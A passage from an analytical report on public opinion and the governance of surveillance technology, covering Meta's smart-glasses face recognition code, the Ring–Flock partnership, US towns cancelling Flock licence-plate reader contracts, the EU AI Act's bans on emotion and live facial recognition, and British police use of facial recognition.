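Meta designed NameTag to turn each face captured by its smart glasses into a biometric signature and compare it with signatures stored on the wearer's phone. Meta had put the code in an app with more than 50 million downloads while saying publicly that it had made no final decision about facial recognition. It removed the code a day after WIRED's report and denied that the two were related, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the reporting "incredibly misleading".

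NameTag would tell wearers the names of people they look at, which is much closer to the broad identification Meta said in 2021 it was leaving behind than to unlocking a phone. The 2021 announcement did allow for some of this, since Pesenti said the company would explore on-device recognition and NameTag would match faces on the user's phone. But he also promised that Meta would "continue to be public about intended use", and users instead learned about the code from journalists.

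Horne's article included a reader poll on face recognition in smart glasses, and 68% chose "Oh hell no!". Only 69 people voted, and they had chosen to read an article about the subject, so the poll is very weak evidence of what the public thinks. Press attention is more likely to have caused the removal than any measured shift in opinion.

The Illinois law was invoked again in September 2026, when parents from Illinois and California filed a proposed class action on behalf of themselves and their children. They accuse Meta of illegally collecting children's Facebook and Instagram photos for the glasses' face recognition, and of training image-generating AI on such photos. Meta says the suit has no merit, and the plaintiffs have yet to prove their claims. But they were able to sue before Meta had released NameTag, without waiting for a scandal or a vote.

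### Ring and Flock

Amazon's 2020 pause on police use of its facial recognition never covered Ring, its home security company. By February 2026, Ring's doorbell cameras had a feature called Familiar Faces, which scans everyone in view and compares them with faces the owner has saved. Amazon was therefore selling facial recognition to households while refusing to sell it to police, which didn't break its promise.

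In October 2025 Ring announced a planned partnership with Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate readers to police. Ring's Community Requests tool already let local police ask camera owners for footage, and the partnership would have let requests and footage pass through Flock's software. Pressure on Ring grew over the winter because Flock had reportedly given ICE access to its camera network, according to Slashdot's *Ring Cancels Its Partnership With Flock Safety After Surveillance Backlash* (2026). Flock says it has no contract with ICE but can't stop police departments from sharing their own data.

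On Sunday 8 February, during the Super Bowl, Ring advertised Search Party, a feature that uses AI and neighbourhood cameras to find lost dogs. Viewers called it sinister and asked whether it could track people. On Tuesday the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that Ring might combine the neighbourhood search with its face recognition. On Thursday Ring (2026) announced that it and Flock had made a "joint decision" to cancel their partnership, which was not the subject of the advertisement.

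Ring said the work would need "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". The company didn't mention the advertisement, and added that no customer's video had gone to Flock because the integration had never launched. Flock also called the decision mutual. The review may have found the project too expensive, but the date is very unlikely to have been a coincidence. Since the ICE complaints had begun earlier, the advertisement probably hastened a decision that Ring already had reasons to make.

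Ring gave up very little. Police could still ask owners for video through Community Requests, and Ring kept the two features that had alarmed people, Search Party and Familiar Faces. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged Amazon to drop Familiar Faces and wrote that the backlash had "confirmed public opposition" to Ring's monitoring (Fortune, *Amazon’s Ring decides maybe partnering with a police surveillance firm*, 2026). Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, told Gioino that there was a lot of controversy on social media but that it might not reflect the wider population (*Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, 2026).

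Social media posts aren't enough to settle that disagreement, but Ring didn't have to settle it before acting. The complaints were loud and the product had no users, so cancelling it was an easy way to respond, whatever most customers thought.

### What a promise is worth without a law

Amazon's pause applied to police forces everywhere, but they could still buy from other suppliers. A ban like San Francisco's stops a department from using the technology, whoever sells it.

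Promises are also hard to check. IBM and Amazon announced no audits or public reports, and Amazon's sales to police had become public only because the ACLU revealed them. Neither commitment has an end date, but each company decides what its promise covers and can change it without a vote. Google changed its own commitments in 2025, when it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

The companies most readily gave up things they would lose little by dropping, such as an integration Ring had not launched and sales Microsoft had no plans to make. The main exception is Facebook's tagging system, but Facebook had already paid $650 million. If Amazon resumed sales to police, it would face criticism and perhaps another long campaign, but probably not a payment that large. A voluntary pause is most useful for giving legislators time to act. Amazon asked Congress for rules within a year, but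 more than six years later it can still end the pause itself.

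## Licence-plate cameras in US towns

US towns usually get licence-plate readers through a contract with a supplier, which they can end without a new law or a change in the company's policy. Nearly 300 towns, cities and counties ended such contracts between January 2025 and October 2026.

Licence-plate cameras beside roads photograph every passing vehicle. Software reads the plate, records features such as the vehicle's make, and stores this information with the time and place. Police get an alert when a car on a wanted list goes by, and they can search the stored records to see where any car has been. Flock Safety, the leading supplier, says more than 5,000 police agencies use its system. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said the network has more than 120,000 cameras in 49 states and scans over 20 billion vehicles a month, as Gioino reported in *Flock is going from the center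 of the surveillance debate* (2026). That is roughly 5,500 vehicles a day for each camera.

Flock also lets police departments share their records, so an officer in one state can trace a car through towns in another. This sharing turned thousands of local purchases into a national network. It also weakened local control, because a council can set rules for its own police but not for the outside officers who search its data. No federal law governs plate readers, and state rules vary widely, according to The Dispute Index's *San Diego plate reader internal affairs searches and shutoff vote* (2026).

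### How opinion turned

In 2025 a majority of Americans in a national survey supported licence-plate cameras. In a YouGov survey of 20,000 people in August 2026, 46% opposed having them in their communities and 38% supported it. These figures come from Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*, which quotes TechCrunch's summary of a survey first given to The Washington Post. The summary doesn't include the survey questions, and opinion could have shifted less than the figures suggest if the wording changed between the two years.

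The National Policing Institute, a research organisation that works with police departments, found even more opposition in its survey of 1,435 adults. *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* reports that 54.4% opposed police use of the readers in their community, 34.6% supported it and 11% were undecided. Opponents of police facial recognition never outnumbered supporters in Pew's national survey, so plate readers were the less popular technology by the time councils turned against them.

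But Police1's *Survey* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of the same respondents favoured keeping existing programmes. Since 54% opposed the cameras, at least about 14% of respondents, or about a quarter of the opponents, said they opposed the cameras and also wanted to keep the ones already running.

The answers depended far more on what police would use the cameras for. Among respondents, 88.3% accepted using them to search for missing or abducted children, but only 17.7% accepted using them to monitor protests. This means at least three quarters of the people who opposed the cameras accepted them for finding a missing child. A single figure for opposition therefore combines people who want the cameras removed with a probably larger group who want police to use them for fewer purposes.

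Many opponents also seemed willing to reconsider if the rules were better. NPI asked people which measures would most raise their confidence, and 41.8% chose independent outside audits. Asked how they would react if their police department adopted the safeguards they had picked, 57.5% said their support would rise and 2.9% said it would fall. People are not always good at predicting their own reactions, so the 57.5% figure is probably too high.

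Arguments had much less effect. Accurate but one-sided messages moved people's policy preferences by only 4.4 points in one direction and 3 in the other. A year of news about the cameras may have more effect than a paragraph in a survey, just as Danish voters shifted more than readers of a single article. But the small effect makes it unlikely that campaigners' slogans alone turned a majority in favour into a plurality against.

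Two other results suggest that some people cared strongly about the issue. Opposition was 67.6% among people aged 25 to 34 and 40.6% among those aged 65 and over, the only age group with more supporters than opponents. And 11.6% of respondents said that worry about the cameras had affected which route they took, or whether they made a trip at all, in the previous twelve months.

Party loyalty probably explains little of the change. NPI found that opinion did not split cleanly along political lines, and politicians were not cleanly divided either. On 26 August 2026, Democratic-leaning Tempe and Republican-leaning Cave Creek, both in Arizona, dropped Flock within three hours of each other. Hawley opened his Senate investigation the same day, and Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent at the other end of the political spectrum, promised legislation against the network. By then YouGov's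 respondents would have had few party cues to follow.

### How many places cancelled, and why

The fullest count comes from the Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm that is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over their warrantless use of plate readers. Its database lists 284 local governments that cancelled a contract or let it lapse from the start of 2025 to 22 October 2026. About 20 of the entries date from 2025, when YouGov still found majority support. More than 200 date from August 2026 or later.

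The figure of 284 is a little under 6% of Flock's 5,000 agencies, but the comparison is rough. The database counts governments, while Flock counts agencies, and a single county can contain several. The database includes trials and contracts that ended before any camera went up, and it lists both Newport, Kentucky, and Newburgh, New York, twice. It leaves out places that only paused, as the Los Angeles police did in July 2026, and places that switched supplier. The places also had very different numbers of cameras. St. Paul, Minnesota, had two of its own to remove, according to MPR News' *St. Paul mayor, police chief announce removal of Flock cameras* (2026), while San Diego had 500.

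Even so, the great majority of Flock's customers evidently kept their cameras. Since more Americans opposed the cameras than supported them, there must be many towns where opponents outnumber supporters and the cameras are still running. Congruence between policy and local opinion is therefore probably low. The timing of cancellations is better evidence of responsiveness, because they became far more common after national opinion had turned against the cameras. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the same news stories could have influenced both the public and the councils.

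The database records a line or two on why each place acted. The table sorts the 30 entries for October 2026 by the main reason given and adds examples from other months.

| Main reason recorded | October 2026 entries | Examples from other months |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' objections | 11 | Wylie, Texas, after a petition from 700 residents |
| Cost | 3 | Greenfield, Massachusetts, which ran out of funds for the cameras |
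| Officer misuse | 2 | Chandler, Arizona, after an audit found misuse |
| Federal immigration access | 0 | Woodburn, Oregon, after an audit found that ICE had access |
| State action | 0 | Leon County, Florida, after the state revoked roadside permits |
| Other, such as data security or lost trust | 9 | St. Louis County, Minnesota, after thieves took half the cameras |
| None given | 5 | Searcy, Arkansas |

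Residents' objections are the most common reason, but the categories overlap. Residents often objected because they had read about misuse or immigration agents, and officials may prefer to say they listened to the public than that they bought a poor product. Sometimes there were few objectors. Davidson County, North Carolina, ended its contract after 14 people spoke against the cameras at a hearing. A council that hears only from 14 opponents learns that some residents care enough to turn up, but very little about majority opinion.

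Officer misuse gave residents a specific complaint. An August 2026 Washington Post investigation, which Gioino cites, found more than 50 officers accused, charged or convicted over misuse of plate readers, some of whom had tracked former partners. An officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*. Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, removed cameras from its parks in response to reports of abuse nationwide.

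Fear of federal immigration enforcement was prominent in some earlier cancellations, including those in Lynnwood and Edmonds in Washington state and in South Tucson, Arizona. State governments prompted other cancellations with little regard to local opinion. Florida's transport department revoked permits for cameras on state roads, and several counties then ended their contracts. In Texas, Plano switched off its cameras after the governor ordered state agencies to stop funding the technology. These state-led cancellations don't show that councils respond to voters, although the state officials may themselves have been responding to voters.

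Police chiefs and sheriffs made eight of the 30 October decisions themselves. The police chief in Martinsville, Virginia, let a contract run out because "we just can't convince the public to trust the Flock system". A department that depends on witnesses and volunteers has its own reason to give up a tool that makes residents suspicious. New York's police, however, have kept facial recognition despite a long campaign against it.

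The camera contracts were also easy to end. When one expires, people who want to keep the cameras may have to win a new vote, whereas the expiry of a temporary ban, such as California's on facial recognition in body cameras, puts that burden on the ban's supporters. Some contracts renew automatically, but a council can usually give notice. ABC13 Houston's *Manvel city council votes to end Flock camera use* (2026) describes a Texas council that planned to cover its 21 cameras within 48 hours and give Flock 30 days' notice. Many of the members who spoke against the cameras had voted for them in 2024.

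Cancelling a contract rarely stops a later council from signing a new one. A few places went further: Bolivar, Missouri, and Sedona, Arizona, banned plate readers, and El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and required council approval for any new ones. A town also can't remove its neighbours' cameras. Asheville, North Carolina, cancelled its contract, but other local governments still operate cameras inside the city.

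### From discovery to vote in Pflugerville and San Diego

Pflugerville, a city near Austin, Texas, dropped its Flock camera deal soon after a resident showed the council that 459 outside agencies had run 1.6 million searches of the city's cameras (Petrovich, *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface*, 2026). A search of the whole network probably counts in the total for every town whose records it covers, so few of those searches may have concerned anyone in Pflugerville. But the figure showed that the city's records were pooled with those of other towns, and that agencies outside the council's control were using cameras local taxpayers had paid for.

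In August 2026 the council voted unanimously to cancel the $87,500 contract and cover the cameras. Two months later it passed the SAFE Act, which tightens oversight of AI, surveillance tools and data sharing (Leh, 2026, *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance*). The act covers the technology more generally than the cancellation, which affected only one supplier.

San Diego took much longer. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on cameras in its streetlights, mainly to study traffic and parking. Police began using them in 2018 to solve crimes, and privacy, civil rights and immigrant groups formed a coalition, TRUST SD, in response. The city switched off the whole system in 2020. The Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), a member of the coalition, reprints this history from the San Diego Union-Tribune in *The Flock fight was not a one-off*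 (2026).

San Diego then passed an ordinance that created a privacy board and required regular reviews of surveillance technology. Cameras returned under the ordinance in 2023, when the council approved 500 equipped with Flock's plate readers, according to the City of San Diego's *Crime-Solving Cameras First to Receive Authorization Under Surveillance Ordinance* (2023). Police said they did not share the data with other agencies, but outside agencies, including Border Patrol and ICE, ran nearly 13,000 searches before the department discovered and ended their access.

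Objections to the cameras failed repeatedly after that, even when residents organised against them. In November 2025 the privacy board recommended that the city stop using Flock, and a council committee voted unanimously to ignore the advice (KPBS, 2025). The full council voted 5–3 in December to keep the readers. In April 2026 police signed another Flock contract while hundreds of residents were coming to City Hall to object, a coalition leader told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). In June, after hours of public comment, the council passed a budget that kept the readers (Gotta, 2026, *Mayor Gloria to sign City Council-passed budget, despite reservations*).

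In October Stephen Whitburn, a San Diego councilmember who had repeatedly voted for the licence-plate readers, withdrew support, saying that families and workers feared immigration agents were using the cameras. Eight days later a committee voted to end the programme, but the measure still needed the full council's approval, and Mayor Todd Gloria could veto it (Bowen, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*, 2026). That same month Gloria had said that limiting the readers amounted to "making life easier for criminals".

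The trigger came on 12 November. *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that police investigating an officer suspected of a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim had used the readers to look for both people's cars. The police department said its policy allowed such searches. Councilmember Raul Campillo, who had supported the programme, called for its suspension. This gave opponents a likely 6–3 majority, enough to override a veto. Mayor Gloria announced the next day that he would not veto the measure, and said Flock and the city's use of the technology had "clearly lost public trust".

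The council voted 7–0 on 16 November, with two members absent, and ended the streetlight cameras in a second vote. Gloria accepted both decisions. By noon the next day every officer except two administrators had lost access, and by the end of the week Flock had disconnected its services. San Diego appears to be the largest American city to shut down its network of fixed plate readers.

National polls can't show what San Diegans thought, but council members' reasons for changing sides suggest what moved the council. Whitburn cited residents' fears of immigration enforcement, and Campillo cited a breach of trust by the police. The scandal alone would probably not have produced a 7–0 vote, because Whitburn and the committee had already shifted. The annual review also gave opponents a vote that the council president could bring forward from December to November, according to *San Diego City Council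 votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), PANA's reprint of a KPBS report. A city without such a review might have responded to the scandal with an audit.

### The case for keeping the cameras

Police and mayors who defend the readers point to the crimes they help solve. San Diego's readers and streetlight cameras contributed to 229 criminal cases and 166 arrests in 2024, according to Inside San Diego, the city's own news site. Flock says its technology helped with about a million police investigations and found about 10,000 missing people in a year. These are cases in which police used the cameras, and some would have ended the same way without them. But Salida, Colorado, cancelled its cameras for lack of results, and Bland County, Virginia, complained that its cameras helped recover few stolen vehicles.

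Ending a camera contract can hinder police. Austin let its contract expire in June 2025. In May 2026 its Democratic mayor, Kirk Watson, said the cameras could have helped police find three suspects in a citywide shooting spree sooner. Tempe's mayor acknowledged that the cameras had helped officers but judged the risk of misuse too great.

Tempe shut down its licence-plate camera system even though it had safeguards close to those that NPI's respondents wanted, which suggests that better rules might not have satisfied the critics. The city's monthly audits had found no misuse, and earlier in August it had stopped sharing data automatically with other agencies and opened a public transparency site. Perhaps the safeguards came too late to restore trust, or perhaps the people who lobby a council are more firmly opposed than the people who answer surveys.

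San Jose's council kept its cameras but restricted the data and their use, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Jose City Council approves plan to restrict Flock camera data, usage*. This is closer to the public's stated preferences than removal is. But rules don't prevent every abuse. In September 2026 the city's police department said it had fired an officer for sharing Flock data with a relative who was a suspect in a domestic violence case, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Jose police officer fired for allegedly sharing Flock camera data* (2026).

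In August 2026, six months after Ring cancelled its planned partnership with Flock, Flock cut its default storage time from 30 days to seven, made its misuse-detection tool mandatory, and required officers to enter a case code before searching stored data. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, asked states to make illegal use of the data a crime. DeFlock, a group that campaigns against the cameras, rejected the changes and said the cameras were "coming down". More than 110 of the cancellations on the Institute for Justice's list date from September and October, so the changes evidently didn't end the backlash.

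Some places objected mainly to the supplier. Denver dropped Flock in February 2026 and hired Axon, another police technology company, to run its plate readers under new rules on storing data and sharing it with federal authorities. The institute's list excludes such switches because drivers are still on camera. In nearby Englewood, the council dropped Flock and also refused to replace its cameras with Axon's. Tempe said it would not look for another supplier either.

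Each cancellation may now make others more likely. A town that leaves removes its cameras from the shared network, so the remaining towns get less for their money. Richmond, Virginia, decided in October not to renew its contract when it expires in July 2027, and its mayor called the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it.

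## Emotion recognition and live facial recognition in the EU AI Act

The European Union (EU) wrote a single law, the AI Act, for all 27 member states, whereas American towns ended their camera contracts one at a time. Article 5 of the Act lists the uses of AI that it forbids. Two entries are useful to compare because the same institutions negotiated them at the same time. One concerns emotion recognition, software said to infer feelings or intentions from faces, voices or body signals. The other concerns live facial recognition, in which police scan faces in a public place and compare them with a watchlist as people pass.

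Campaigners and politicians argued far more about live facial recognition than about emotion recognition. Yet police can still get permission to use live facial recognition against a long list of crimes, while employers and schools may use emotion recognition only for medical or safety reasons.

### How the list of bans took shape

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws, which pass only if both the European Parliament and the Council agree. Voters elect the Parliament's members directly, while the Council consists of ministers from the national governments. Both are veto points, meaning that either can stop a measure by refusing to agree to it.

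Pressure over facial recognition began before the Commission had a draft. In January 2020, Parliament invited the Commission to assess a moratorium, according to IEU Monitoring. That November, digital rights groups in five countries launched a campaign against its spread (Statewatch, *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*). Just before the Commission published its proposal, the Greens in Parliament complained in a statement that a leaked draft contained no ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces (published by their member Patrick Breyer as *Majority of Respondents to European Poll and Greens/EFA Call on Commission*, 2021).

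The version that the Commission presented on 21 April 2021 did ban police from using live facial recognition in public, with some exceptions, as Fortune's *Ban facial recognition in all publicly accessible spaces* (2021) reported. Campaigners may therefore have won a last-minute change, or the Greens may not have counted a ban with exceptions as a ban.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes that emotion recognition was not on the Commission's list of prohibited uses. The Commission wanted people to be told when software was reading their emotions. It classed police and border uses as high-risk, which meant they were legal but subject to duties such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

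Two months later, the EU's data protection authorities asked for much more in a joint opinion. It came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions. Their press release, *EDPB & EDPS call for ban on use of AI* (2021), called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people's faces, walks, voices or other features in public places "in any context", which would cover shops as well as police. It also called emotion inference "highly undesirable" and said lawmakers should prohibit it, with exceptions such as some health care uses. The opinion was not binding, but it put a ban on emotion recognition on the agenda.

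In December 2022, the national governments agreed on a position that widened the police exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition and left emotion recognition off the list of bans. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It wanted to ban live facial recognition without exceptions, and to ban emotion recognition in workplaces, schools, policing and border control. The centre-right group, the largest in Parliament, tried and failed to restore some police exceptions. Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks.

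| Stage | Emotion recognition | Live facial recognition in public |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | Legal, with a duty to tell people | Police ban with exceptions |
| Data protection authorities, June 2021 | Ban, except for some health uses | Ban for everyone |
| National governments, December 2022 | Legal, with duties | Police ban with wider exceptions |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Ban in workplaces, schools, policing and border control | Ban for everyone |
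| Final Act, 2024 | Ban in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions | Police ban with exceptions |

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Parliament got half of what it wanted on emotion recognition, where the Commission and the governments had proposed no ban. The result on live facial recognition was much closer to the governments' position.

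### A use that few people had heard of

Pew surveyed 11,004 US adults in December 2022 and published the results in April 2023. Seven in ten opposed employers using face recognition to analyse employees' facial expressions, and 9% were in favour. Fewer opposed using it to track how often workers take breaks, with 52% against and 25% in favour.

British opinion was similar. In *The Future of Biometric Technology for Policing and Law Enforcement*, Stockwell, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked 662 UK adults whether the law should ban, regulate or leave alone 11 uses of biometric systems, which measure people's bodies or behaviour. Majorities wanted to ban only two uses, scoring job interviews (63%) and tracking the engagement of students or employees (60%). Neither item mentioned emotions, but both describe what emotion recognition companies sell to employers and schools. Only 5% wanted to ban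 biometric searches for criminal suspects in crowded areas, and 81% wanted explicit rules for them.

Before the survey, 91% of the same respondents knew that some systems measure physical features such as fingerprints or faces, but only 49% knew that others measure behaviour such as facial expressions or tone of voice. Many of those who wanted a ban were probably thinking about the subject for the first time, so their answers are very weak evidence of how much the issue mattered to them.

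Neither survey could have shown EU lawmakers what their voters wanted. Pew's respondents were American. Stockwell and colleagues surveyed people in the UK, which had already left the EU, and their report came out three months after the December deal. The European polls that politicians and campaigners quoted concerned facial recognition. Campaign groups usually mentioned emotions only in passing. According to Statewatch's *Global call to stop facial recognition surveillance*, a joint statement by more than 110 organisations listed emotion monitoring among the dangers of biometric surveillance, but demanded that governments stop using facial recognition in public places and on migrants.

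The argument that led to the ban came largely from scientists. Emotion recognition products rely on the idea that people share a distinct facial expression for each emotion. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that faces are not a reliable guide to feelings. People scowled when angry less than a third of the time, and they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentration. If that is right, software that reads expressions more accurately would not solve the problem, because expressions don't reliably show what people feel.

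Emotion recognition was unusually hard to defend because the science behind it was doubtful, and better training data could not fix that. By contrast, when *Gender Shades* showed that face analysis made more errors on darker-skinned women, companies could promise to improve their data. The Act's preamble cites both the doubtful science and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, who can hardly refuse to be scanned.

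### The companies that had already stopped

Two prominent sellers had backed away before Parliament voted. HireVue, an American company whose software assesses recorded job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, though it continued to score what they said. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, had complained about the company to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. HireVue's chief executive acknowledged that public criticism was part of the reason for the change, and the company said that the visual analysis added little to its predictions.

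In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would remove the features of its face analysis service that guess people's emotions, gender or age. New customers could not use them from then on, and existing customers had a year to stop. The company cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are. It kept emotion detection in an app that describes the world to blind people.

Public disapproval influenced HireVue through a small number of critics with a specific complaint, much as the ACLU's campaign influenced Amazon. HireVue and Microsoft gave up little, since facial data hardly improved HireVue's product and the features Microsoft withdrew were a small part of its cloud business. But the withdrawals mattered for the law. By the time the negotiators met, one of the world's largest technology companies, Microsoft, had already said publicly that the science behind emotion recognition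 was too weak, so other sellers would have struggled to argue that it was sound.

### What employers and schools may still do

*Article 5* (2024) bans selling, putting into service or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for systems intended for medical or safety reasons. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment and probation periods.

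Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) explains that only systems that use biometric data count as emotion recognition. Software that infers a worker's mood from typing rhythm, posture or facial expression is therefore illegal. The ban doesn't cover software that infers mood from the words of an email, although the worker might object just as much.

The Act also distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a haulage company can use a camera that detects a drowsy driver. Under the guidelines, the two exceptions are narrow, so an employer can't justify general monitoring of stress at work as a safety measure.

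Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal. A shop can study customers' reactions to a display, and an advertiser can test a commercial on volunteers, if they meet the Act's other duties and data protection law. Police and border guards can use it too, as a high-risk system. A call centre may analyse its callers' voices for anger but not its staff's, so a company can keep selling much the same software as long as its customers use it only where the Act allows.

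In 2022, before the AI Act was adopted, the Hungarian data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints for using software that analysed recorded customer calls for emotion, partly to decide whom to call back and partly to assess employees. The authority acted under existing data protection law and did not need a new ban or a poll to do so.

### Europeans on live facial recognition

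European polls on facial recognition have produced conflicting results. YouGov surveyed people in ten EU countries in March 2021, and the Greens publicised the results the day before the Commission published its proposal. Among respondents who took a position, 55% opposed facial recognition in public spaces, as did 61% of those aged 18 to 34. Opposition was lower among all respondents, including the undecided.

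The Greens' statement also quoted the leaked draft, in which the Commission said a "large majority" in its public consultation favoured a ban, new rules or other limits. That majority combines people who wanted to abolish the technology with people who wanted only a guideline. Respondents also chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public. Campaigners similarly read too much into a 2020 study in which over 80% of Europeans opposed sharing their facial data with authorities (Statewatch's *Ban biometric mass surveillance*), since people can object to that and still want the police to use facial recognition to find a murderer.

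Three years later, IE University in Madrid surveyed more than 3,000 people in ten European countries, and about three quarters supported the use of AI, including facial recognition, by police and the military (Biometric Update's *75% of Europeans support police and military use of AI* (2024)). The question covered both police and the military, and several technologies, so the result doesn't show how many people supported scanning crowds. Still, it suggests that the 2021 majority against facial recognition was not firm.

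In that survey, opposition was highest in France (32.1%), Spain (31.7%) and the UK (31.4%), and support was highest in Romania and Poland, at around 84%. The EU ban covers Poland and Romania, but Britain has no similar ban. Polish and Romanian police therefore face tighter limits than British police, the opposite of what we would expect if national opinion determined the rules.

### The exceptions that governments obtained

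Police in the EU may use live facial recognition in public for three purposes. They can search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They can try to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific and imminent threat to people's lives. They can also look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, including murder, rape, organised robbery and environmental crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

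A court or an independent authority has to approve each police use of live facial recognition in advance. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. They must also assess the effect on people's rights and register the system in an EU database. Most importantly, police can use the exceptions to the ban only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. Each state can set stricter conditions or allow none of the exceptions.

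The German state of Hesse used the option early. In July 2025 police in Frankfurt began scanning faces in the district around the main railway station, with judges approving whom they looked for. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament made it an offence to attend events such as Budapest Pride and allowed police to identify participants with facial recognition. Attending a march falls far short of the four-year sentence threshold for using live recognition to find suspects. But the EU ban covers only live recognition, and searching recorded footage afterwards is legal under looser conditions. Whether the Hungarian law broke the ban depends partly on how quickly the police ran the search.

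Campaigners regard the ban as weak mainly because it covers live identification but not later searches of recorded footage. It may make little difference to someone filmed at a demonstration whether the police identify them in ten seconds or the next day. Parliament's 2023 text would have allowed later searches only for serious crimes and with a judge's approval. The final text kept an approval requirement for some searches.

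Police in Europe already used biometric surveillance, so they stood to lose from restrictions on it. According to EUbusiness, a 2021 report for the campaign network European Digital Rights found that authorities and companies in Germany and the Netherlands had made such surveillance routine, and that Poland was starting to catch up. The network opposes the technology, but its findings are consistent with how the governments negotiated.

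### Britain expands first and legislates later

Britain has no equivalent of Article 5, and its police have expanded live facial recognition quickly. At least 13 forces have used it, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*. Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, about one per 18,800 faces, and London's police scanned 1.7 million in the first four months of 2026 (Statewatch, *Police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, 2026). In May 2026 London's force used it at a protest for the first time.

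The same force has also put cameras on lampposts instead of vans. During a six-month trial in Croydon, in south London, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, or one for about every 2,700 people. The force plans to install similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)). The force reported that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, but there was no comparison with a similar area without cameras, so nobody can say how much of the fall the cameras caused.

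*Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that 64% of people surveyed in England and Wales supported police use of facial recognition and 11% opposed it. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, commissioned the survey of 3,920 people aged 16 and over in January 2025. Live scanning for suspects was always or usually acceptable to 59%, sometimes to 29% and never to 8%.

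Even among the 8%, opposition often depended on the offence. When shown a list, 54% of them accepted live facial recognition for murder, and only 30% still rejected it for every offence. Of all respondents, 81% accepted it at airports and 64% at protests, but only 37% on residential streets. Only 22% had heard a lot or a fair amount about police using it to find criminals.

The wording of the Home Office survey may have raised support. Before answering, respondents read about a camera van whose software alerts an officer, who checks the match before approaching anyone. The description did not mention wrong matches, although 49% later picked false identification from a list of concerns. But the Home Office's sponsorship is unlikely to explain the result, because King's College London, the Alan Turing Institute and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner found similar support, according to Parliament's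 research office, POST. In a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people reported by Policing Insight, almost 80% were comfortable with police using the technology to find people on watchlists, but only about 55% trusted the police with it.

Public support for facial recognition goes together with support for rules on it. Both sides of the debate can draw on a 2019 survey of 4,109 adults by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The Home Office's report cites its finding that around 70% of people supported police use in criminal investigations. Identity Week's *UK group calls for halt to face recognition projects* reported that 55% wanted the government to restrict police use. More recently, over four in ten people said in a poll that police should use the technology only once laws are in place, according to the civil liberties group Liberty.

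Those laws don't exist yet. Police rely on what POST calls a "patchwork" of general laws on privacy, data protection and equality. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom police cameras had scanned twice, challenged South Wales Police and won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition* (2023) stresses that the court found a legal framework for live facial recognition and faulted the force for not fully complying with it. That reading is generous, because the judges also held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras.

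The government consulted on a new framework from December 2025 to February 2026, but announced before the consultation closed that the number of live facial recognition vans would rise from ten to 50 (University of Reading). The decision to expand therefore didn't depend on the public's responses.

In November 2026 the government promised a law that would allow police to use the technology only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. An independent watchdog could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026). William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics, welcomed the plan but asked who would judge whether a use was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough money (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026).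 As of mid-November, the government had not yet presented the bill to Parliament.

British policy matches public opinion on the use of live facial recognition, since most people accept it and the police use it. Policy has lagged behind opinion on safeguards. A majority already wanted restrictions in 2019, but the government took seven years to propose specific ones, and by then police had built the technology into their work.

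### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

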